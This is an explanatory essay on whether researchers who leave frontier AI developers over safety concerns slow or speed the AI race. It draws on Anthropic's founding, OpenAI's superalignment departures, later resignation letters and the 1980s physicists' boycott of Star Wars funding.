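Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, also left, along with the policy director, Jack Clark, and several researchers. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior jobs, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

Several of them had done as much as anyone to make OpenAI's models more capable. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan had led research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power or size. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes Amodei arguing that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release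 it immediately. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. He hoped a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe.

When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure, it said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development, and that it supported them. OpenAI declined to comment when Vox asked about the split in 2023.

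The founders told Vox that they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they had left because they opposed OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or the sale of AI products. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and said the disagreement was about how to do such things. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that people who do good technical work for a dishonest leader are just contributing to something bad.

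Amodei had plenty of opportunity to use voice because he helped set OpenAI's research direction. Musk's lawsuit produced some evidence that Amodei also set conditions. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever about a passage in his memo on Altman. According to the passage, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Neither condition was that OpenAI slow its research. The founders' public accounts mention arguments but no joint threat to resign. Amodei told Fridman that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

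A threat to quit over a pause might have been unusually powerful in 2020, because few rivals were ready to take over the work. Hao reports that Jeff Dean couldn't persuade Google's leaders to pool the company's computers to train one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them two years later. A pause at OpenAI could therefore have delayed frontier AI development by much more than the few months it might today. But the people in the best position to make that threat most wanted to build GPT-3.

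Paul Christiano, who led some of OpenAI's safety research, left at about the same time but started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic's founders could therefore have worked on safety without starting another frontier developer, though a nonprofit the size of Christiano's couldn't have trained frontier models to study.

### What the two companies did next

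OpenAI lost much of the leadership behind GPT-3 but kept the model and the supercomputer. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. To make ChatGPT helpful and polite, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano, Amodei, Brown and others had published an influential version of that method in 2017, so OpenAI could keep using it after they left. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. The departures may explain some of the wait, but so may the time OpenAI needed to get bigger computers and test the model.

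Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety groups, led the investment. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, notes this while questioning those groups' independence. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. In March 2023, it explained that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research before releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. By then ChatGPT was famous, and Anthropic thought the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed enough to begin releasing it.

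At first, Anthropic gave access to Claude only to users it approved. An anonymous forum post, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, asked the company to keep access restricted. One commenter replied that Anthropic's staff were probably already considering such concerns, and the poster deleted most of the post. Anthropic released Claude 2 to the public in July 2023.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team before he quit in about August 2026. According to his *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to think it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

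Anthropic's revenue grew just as quickly. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, when the company was valued at $61 billion. On 19 November 2026 it listed its shares after raising $81 billion, the largest public offering on record. The Week's *Anthropic* described it as a $1 trillion company and said nearly all of its 5,300 employees were millionaires. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, on the day of the listing its newest model, Fable 5.2, was three points ahead of OpenAI's best on the Artificial Analysis index and level with it on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

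### Evidence that the exit quickened the race

Anthropic may have hastened ChatGPT's release even while holding back Claude. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread through OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. If so, Anthropic's restraint did little to reduce the pressure on OpenAI to launch, because OpenAI's managers couldn't tell how long it would last. However, OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4, so the rumours probably brought the first popular chatbot forward by months rather than years.

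The exit may also have drawn more people into building frontier models. Zarkesh joined largely because he thought Anthropic's founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Some recruits like him might otherwise have gone to universities, other industries or safety nonprofits. If ten people leave one developer, start another and attract a hundred who would never have worked for the first, the industry gains far more research effort than the first developer loses.

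Anthropic's example may also make building advanced AI seem more acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira as saying that if a company so worried about AI is building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". YouTuber Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. It is hard to measure whether Anthropic's example has encouraged anyone, since investors had strong financial reasons to fund AI anyway.

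Jacob Coxon worked at both companies before he resigned from Anthropic. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. On this account, the founders' worries gave Anthropic a reason to go faster.

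### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He had left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". Hundreds of conversations with people outside the company then strengthened his doubts.

He thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers (a technique called distillation). He is more worried about its hostility towards competitors and China, which he says has hampered cooperation on safety.

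The letter argues that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying it can't trust others to lead, so its own speed would be harder to defend if OpenAI were trustworthy. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much this had affected his own thinking until he left. He lists Anthropic's promise to pause under certain conditions, which it dropped, among the safety policies he thinks gave way to competition. He also mentions zero data retention, an option under which Anthropic doesn't store what business customers send to Claude. The company had decided to end it, then reversed the decision.

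According to ITHome's *Former Anthropic researcher: Amodei and Altman should sit down and talk*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, Zarkesh had been frightened by what looked like carelessness at OpenAI but now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. He also objected that Amodei's latest essay had only one sentence on an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He argues that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them.

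That disclosure concerned perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its models' figures without any promise that rivals would do the same, and Zarkesh sees this as an act of good faith that could help companies agree on a pace. He concedes that perplexity is only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a rule based on it.

Zarkesh's evidence on Anthropic's culture is better than his evidence on its effect on the world. He worked there for nearly two years and could see how colleagues talked about OpenAI, but he had no comparable view of how Google or OpenAI decided what to train. He may also have spent his three months outside the company among people who were more critical of Anthropic than his colleagues were. He does not think Anthropic should close, and says it deserves a great deal of credit for letting in outside evaluators,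 delaying its next training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

### Anthropic's defence

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei answers the general charge but not Zarkesh's argument about incentives. He says the founders believed that a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Other developers could copy its published safety methods, and its reports would help the public oversee the industry. He calls this a race to the top, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

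Amodei's most specific evidence comes from hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If so, researchers can pressure an employer they never joined, without anyone having to resign. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the companies or practices, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

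In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied further development to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a framework with a similar purpose that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for its rivals' policies, because the evaluation team that became METR was promoting such policies and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety plans before a summit in November 2023. The embedded evaluators of 2026 are better evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and within weeks Altman had promised to match it and a White House accord had recommended similar steps.

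Amodei has also defended the company's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the points each man made. Calvin's included Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei cited the company's support for a California safety law, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its delay of the Mythos model, and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. Both sets of points could be accurate, because a company can spend heavily on safety and still make its rivals go faster.

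Amodei comes close to admitting this when he writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The dispute is largely about whether the added caution was worth the added speed. According to Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Anthropic argued in June that slowing self-improvement would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson asks why an explosion in AI's abilities would be any safer if it began at Anthropic. Being more careful than its rivals would help Anthropic little if nobody knew how to control the result.

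Anthropic's defenders have a good case that some kind of race would have started even without Anthropic. Google announced the conversational model LaMDA in 2021 and PaLM, which was more than three times the size of GPT-3, in April 2022. ChatGPT, which did the most to start the commercial rush, came from OpenAI after the founders had left. But ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, and Hao reports that GPT-3 had already stirred interest in large models at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies. Anthropic's founders may therefore have done more to start the race while they were at OpenAI than by leaving it.

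### What would settle the question

The simplest way to test how much Anthropic's models added to the frontier is to remove them from the rankings. Without Fable 5.2, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 would have been three points lower, and the best score on Epoch's index would have been the same. So Anthropic's own models were adding little to the frontier by then. But this test assumes that OpenAI would have built the same models on the same dates without Anthropic as a competitor, which Anthropic's critics deny.

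Internal records would be better evidence. Messages from OpenAI and Google would support the first reading if they showed managers bringing forward launches or buying more chips because of Anthropic, and the second if they showed managers adding tests because job candidates had asked about them. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's messages public, but the suit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so they only partly explain why the company trained or released each model.

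Someone could also ask Anthropic's employees where they would have worked if the company had never existed. The more of them who would have joined another frontier developer, the less Anthropic has added to the industry's research effort. Their answers would be hard to trust, since most of them have become rich there and, as Zarkesh says of himself, would find it painful to think their work had done harm.

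Even perfect records would not show what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had not started the company. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more cautious, or they might have lost the same arguments while helping it build GPT-4 sooner. If they had followed Christiano into nonprofit work, there might be one fewer company in the race today, or investors might have given the same billions to someone less worried about safety. Anthropic could look harmful or helpful depending on which of these alternatives it is compared with.

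## Whether safety-motivated resignations help less careful developers

Researchers who consider resigning over safety often hear that careful people who quit leave the field to careless ones. This warning implies three claims: the old employer becomes less careful because the people who argued for caution have gone, rivals gain skilled staff and speed up, and a less careful company takes the lead. Any of these can be true without the others. If a safety team moves to a university, for example, its old company may become more reckless even though no rival has gained staff.

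### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. The team was to be led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use a lot of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

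In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people who said that the team never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI might not yet have broken its promise when the team's leaders left. Staff who threatened to quit to protect the promise would have had trouble saying when the company had broken it.

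Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever's farewell post expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI, but Leike was much more critical. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research, but had disagreed with its leaders about priorities until they reached "a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Yet he didn't ask his colleagues to resign too. According to Goldman (2024), he told them he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

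OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead a team working on much the same problems, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment research when Leike left, moved to Anthropic in August.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April, estimated that summer that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Hirschman described this kind of slow loss, in which the most worried members leave. Managers might have been more worried if all fourteen people had left at once over the missing computing power.

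Some of the team's research continued. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Leike's group at Anthropic took up the same subject, and Kokotajlo said that some people who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

### Whether OpenAI became less careful

Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to get computing power for it. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on researchers who wanted to publish work about the risks of AGI. Both accounts support the claim that a company becomes less careful when its safety staff leave.

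But the staff had lost much of their influence before they resigned. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of it from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after that November, so his formal resignation six months later probably changed very little. If managers had already stopped listening to the safety staff, OpenAI would have become less careful even without the resignations.

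OpenAI's later actions are mixed evidence. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. The company set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. But in October it disbanded its Readiness team, whose members included Rosie Campbell, a signatory of the 2023 staff letter. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony, the team studied the risks of AGI and was particularly worried about a few companies gaining too much power.

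OpenAI also kept releasing more capable models. In January 2025, Altman said he would bring some releases forward because of a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). If Leike had stayed, OpenAI might have tested those models for longer, but it would have faced the same competitive pressure to release them quickly.

The departures did help to change one OpenAI policy. Employees who left had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. Vox revealed these terms within days of Leike's resignation. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company was fixing the paperwork. The change reduced the financial risk of speaking out for employees who left later.

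### How many researchers rivals gain

Suppose that 100 researchers leave one frontier developer. Sixty join rivals, where they produce 80% of what they produced before, because they have new colleagues and unfamiliar software. The other forty go to universities, nonprofits or jobs outside AI. These numbers are invented, but they show how to do the count:

rivals' gain = 60 × 0.8 = 48

frontier's loss = 100 − 48 = 52

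So the old employer loses 100 researchers, its rivals gain the equivalent of 48, and frontier developers as a whole lose the equivalent of 52. That loss consists of the 40 people who left frontier work and the equivalent of 12 more in lost output, which the movers may recover as they settle in.

Whether this makes the world safer depends on how careful each company is. Suppose each researcher at the old employer adds one unit of risk by making models more capable. The departures remove 100 units there and add 48 times the risk that each researcher adds at the rivals. Total risk rises only if a researcher adds more than about 2.1 times as much risk at the rivals as at the old employer (100 divided by 48). The table repeats the calculation for other destinations.

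| Leavers who join rivals | Rivals gain | Frontier loses | Risk rises if rivals' work is more dangerous by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 84 | 6.3 |
| 60 of 100 | 48 | 52 | 2.1 |
| 90 of 100 | 72 | 28 | 1.4 |

The resignations do harm if ninety of the researchers move to a company half as careful as the one they left. If only twenty move, that company would have to be extraordinarily reckless to cancel the benefit.

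The count assumes that everyone who leaves was making models more capable, which is wrong for many people who resign over safety. A safety researcher who leaves takes some caution away from one company and may bring it to another. She may also get more done after moving. A researcher who couldn't get chips at OpenAI might produce 120% of her old output at a company that supplied them. If ninety of the hundred moved and their output rose that much, the rivals would gain the equivalent of 108 researchers, and the frontier would end up with more research than before. The added research would be bad if it made models more capable, but good if it made them easier to control.

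The two kinds of work overlap. Goldman notes that some of the best ways to stop today's chatbots from writing malware or racist abuse came from researchers worried about future AGI. Methods like these also make a chatbot easier to sell. When Leike's colleagues joined Anthropic, they may have helped it both control its models and compete.

### Whether a less careful company takes the lead

Resignations put a rival ahead only if they slow the former employer, or speed up the rival, by more than the gap between the two. That gap is often only weeks or months, so losing the people who run a large training run could easily be enough, but losing a safety team probably wouldn't be.

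Anthropic gained most visibly from OpenAI's safety departures. Lazzaro (2024) suggested at the time that declining trust in Altman might be helping Anthropic and other competitors to recruit. By late 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI or slightly ahead, depending on the index. If the departures affected the lead at all, they helped a company with a more cautious reputation, though Shaya Zarkesh would say that both companies sped up.

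Researchers who resign can usually choose where to go next, and one who quits because her employer is reckless has little reason to join a company she thinks is worse. Less careful developers are more likely to gain from people who leave for money, or from impatient staff whose employer has paused. Large groups are an exception because they may have only one place to go, as OpenAI's staff did with Microsoft in 2023.

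A less careful company can also take the lead without hiring anyone. Suppose the most cautious developer is two months ahead, and a hundred of its best researchers leave for universities. This slows AI overall because all hundred have stopped doing frontier research, but the cautious company may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Resignations from Anthropic therefore carry a risk that resignations from a more reckless company do not, even if everyone who quits gives up frontier work.

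### Where later leavers went

| Researcher | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit he founded |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, a developer he co-founded |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR |

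In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them. He warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. At METR, he can keep working on this problem without making Anthropic or any rival more capable. He also gives up less access than most people who leave, since METR has had researchers inside OpenAI.

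Other resignations provide less evidence about the argument. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he made only vague references to the company, according to CNN (2026). Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

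People who publicly explained why they quit in 2026 seem more likely to have left frontier work altogether than those who did so in 2024. But there are too few of them to establish a trend, and someone who moves to a competitor for a better job has no reason to publish a letter. Most of the people who recently left Google DeepMind went to competitors.

### Bengio's case for leaving

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also says that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, so it makes little difference which of them wins the race.

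He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He suspects that some researchers inside the companies are reasoning the same way. Kokotajlo made a similar point about OpenAI in 2024, saying that the incentives there naturally led people to conclude that humanity would benefit if their company won.

Bengio wants researchers who quit to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, so it can offer at least some researchers an alternative to a rival developer. Because he is recruiting as well as advising, his advice calls for some caution. His request is still the most favourable case on the earlier count, because rivals would gain nobody if all hundred researchers followed it.

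But safety researchers are the people most likely to answer a letter addressed to those who put safety first, and their departure slows a company least. They may also be the people most willing to sign a joint threat. If thirty of the three hundred letter-writers had left for LawZero a month earlier, their letter would have had 270 names and probably lacked some of its organisers.

### The case for staying

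Bengio acknowledges that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can study models before release, often with more computing power than a university could provide. She can also object to a decision before the company announces it. The Irish Times reported that in September 2026 some employees were urging their top executives to pause development, which outsiders rarely get the chance to do.

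The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought these advantages were worth joining Anthropic for, although he thinks the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. In late 2025, after about seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he left to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought the work suited him unusually well and expected to learn how safety plans he had written about worked in practice.

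Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can share evidence of danger or support regulation in ways that others can't. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he doesn't think his decision depends on it, since one person's work can be good even if the organisation is harmful on balance. He adds that a company could also help bring about a coordinated halt, which he supports, and that the extra time would be of little use if nobody had learned how to make AI safe.

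His answers to the personal risks are more practical. He worried that Anthropic would restrict what he wrote, so he agreed with the company beforehand that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably even if his shares lost value. Because people might take his new job as an endorsement of the company, he also wrote that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race. Few employees are as free to bargain or have readers to whom they can explain themselves.

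A harder objection is that safety staff make continued scaling look acceptable. Customers and regulators may trust a company more because it employs well-known safety researchers, even if those researchers have no power to stop a training run. Their methods can also remove faults that would otherwise delay a release. On this view, a safety researcher who stays and does good work helps the company move faster.

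This is partly true, but companies wouldn't necessarily slow down without her. OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in a few months and kept releasing models. If it had needed those people to look respectable, their departure should have hurt it more. The objection is strongest for a researcher who mainly gets products ready to sell, and weakest for one who finds a danger and can make it known.

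People who stay also learn less than they might expect. In late 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, complains that the company promoted the bill in a way that made it very hard for both insiders and outsiders to object. After public criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside the companies, and sometimes to quit and speak in public, because companies fear losing the people they need. Staying is not always the researcher's choice. Wiblin also discusses the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October.

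### Who would fill the vacant post

Many researchers stay because they expect someone worse to replace them. Benton says people he knows in safety research fear that "less conscientious people" would take their place. A reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal for readers to quit, makes the same argument about researchers who improve models' capabilities. It predicts that the replacement would be almost as good at the job but care far less about extinction, and advises worried staff to stay until many of them can demand a pause together.

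In the earlier count, the hundred posts stayed empty. Suppose instead that the old employer fills some of them with people from outside frontier AI who are 80% as productive as the researchers who left. Filling 65 posts would offset the entire loss of 52 researchers, and any further hires would leave the frontier with more research capacity than before.

The argument that "someone else will do it" assumes that the company would not have hired the replacement anyway. A company that already hires every excellent researcher it can find does not find another one just because somebody resigned. The argument is therefore a weak reason to stay for scarce specialists in training large models. It is more persuasive for a junior engineer whose job could be filled by any of a thousand qualified applicants.

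Safety posts are different again, because the company decides how many to have. When Leike left, his work passed to Schulman, who also cared about alignment and gave it as his reason for joining Anthropic three months later. OpenAI broke up Leike's team, so many of its posts disappeared instead of going to someone less careful. Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2026 petition for tools to slow AI. The argument for staying assumes an indifferent replacement, and Pachocki is hardly indifferent, though he may still be less cautious than Sutskever was.

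Anthropic was moving staff from capabilities to safety work in late 2026, so it might have replaced a departing safety researcher with one of them. Her departure could then have slowed the company's model development slightly without shrinking its safety team. If she went to METR, that would be a good outcome, provided her successor was nearly as good at the work.

Researchers who would be easy to replace have little leverage if they stay, and the more leverage researchers have, the harder it is for them to say that leaving would change nothing.

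Staying at a company to wait for a better moment is also risky. A critic in the forum debate *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* argues that competition has been making companies' internal politics worse, so people who wait for them to improve may wait indefinitely. Kokotajlo considered leaving OpenAI before the November 2023 crisis and later regretted that he hadn't. Researchers who stay can guard against waiting too long by writing down, while they are still undecided, what would make them leave. Carlsmith did some of this before he started his job, writing that he would see being unable to do the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

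## Scientists' pledges to refuse weapons and dangerous research

A researcher who writes down what would make her quit can also write down what kinds of work she will refuse from any employer. Keeping that promise would prevent her from resigning from one developer over a training run and then helping a rival with a similar one. Scientists have made such promises about weapons since at least the 1950s, and more recently about dangerous biology. The largest was a 1985–86 American pledge to take no money for missile defence.

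### The boycott of "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars because its plans included lasers and interceptors in space. In autumn 1984 its managers opened an office, directed by James Ionson, to bring in universities and small businesses.

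Ionson wanted the universities' reputation as well as their research. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that he told researchers in March 1985 that academic participation would add prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous". Paul Gray, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), publicly objected to this use of universities as "political instruments". Ionson's remarks also showed opponents that if the programme needed scientists' approval to get money from Congress, scientists could hurt it by withholding that approval, even if other people did the research.

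Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student in physics at Cornell University, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, began circulating a petition there against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in June 1985. They soon learned that John Kogut and Michael Weissman, two physicists at the University of Illinois, were circulating a similar one, and the four joined forces, according to Physics Today's *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999). Signers of the combined petition promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to refuse too. In extracts published by the American Physical Society, they call the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and say they hope to persuade the public and Congress not to support it. The promise bound each signer immediately, however few others signed.

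By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). In May 1986 the organisers announced 6,500 signatures, from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). The American total eventually passed 7,000, and Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, which was sympathetic to the boycott, counted more than 12,000 signers worldwide.

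### Who signed and who took the money

The signers made up a majority of the leading physics departments but a much smaller share of the people SDI needed. Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of signers worked in fields that were "not germane" to the programme. He had every reason to belittle them, but an SDI official made a related point in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, saying that very little of the programme's research was basic research and that only a small percentage of engineers had signed.

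The budget figures support the officials' view. SDI spending at universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars, according to Science for the People. Even after adjusting for inflation, the 1986 figure was only about a twentieth of the programme's budget. If every university had refused the money, weapons laboratories and defence contractors could still have done most of the work.

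Staff at those laboratories could not easily join the boycott. A professor who turned down an SDI grant kept his salary and could apply to another agency. But for people in government and industry, said Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a promise not to work on SDI was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". He and others therefore wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research. More than 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists signed it, without promising to refuse any work.

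The universities did not run out of willing researchers either. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reported close to 2,000 academic applications for SDI money by August 1985, while the petitions were still spreading. In the first months of 1986 the office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and could fund only 10% of them, or 300. If 57% of the applicants had withdrawn, more than four proposals would still have remained for each grant.

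The same arithmetic applies to any pledge to refuse work. If there are k qualified applicants for each post, and a share s of them refuse, employers have to leave posts empty only when

s > 1 − 1/k

With ten applicants per post, more than 90% would have to refuse. With two, just over half would, and if only one person can do the job, a single refusal is enough. The formula treats all qualified applicants as equally good, so it can understate the effect of the physicists' refusals. Losing the best of ten might have made SDI's research worse even if every grant was still spent. Science for the People quotes Ionson as saying that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. He may have believed it, though his original instructions were to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country.

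Many signers gave up very little. *Interface with the Public*, a teaching case from the American Physical Society, asks whether a new graduate student with other funding would mislead people by pledging to refuse SDI money that she had no plans to seek. A physicist who studied distant galaxies could have asked the same question. But some people outside the weapons laboratories made sacrifices. David Parnas, a computer scientist in Canada, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. Harrison Barrett of the University of Arizona gave up twenty years of work on optical computing because the military had become so interested in it. Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job at a defence contractor in 1987, after 27 years of military research.

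Signing could also be risky for people who depended on other military grants. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, even for basic research. There was also some pressure to sign. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had once run the Pentagon's research agency, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but warned against pressing colleagues to refuse its money in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. Students may feel pressure to sign even a voluntary pledge if their supervisor is collecting signatures.

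A similar pledge by British scientists had much the same result on a smaller scale. By November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in about 30 university departments had signed it, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. Britain had still received £25.7 million in SDI contracts by that autumn, including £8 million for government laboratories, where few academics had any influence.

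### What happened to SDI's budget and reputation

Kogut told The Christian Science Monitor that the organisers wanted to slow SDI's growth to give Congress time to reconsider the programme (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*). The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists the funding each president requested and the amount Congress granted.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Granted ($ billion) | Share granted |
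|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |

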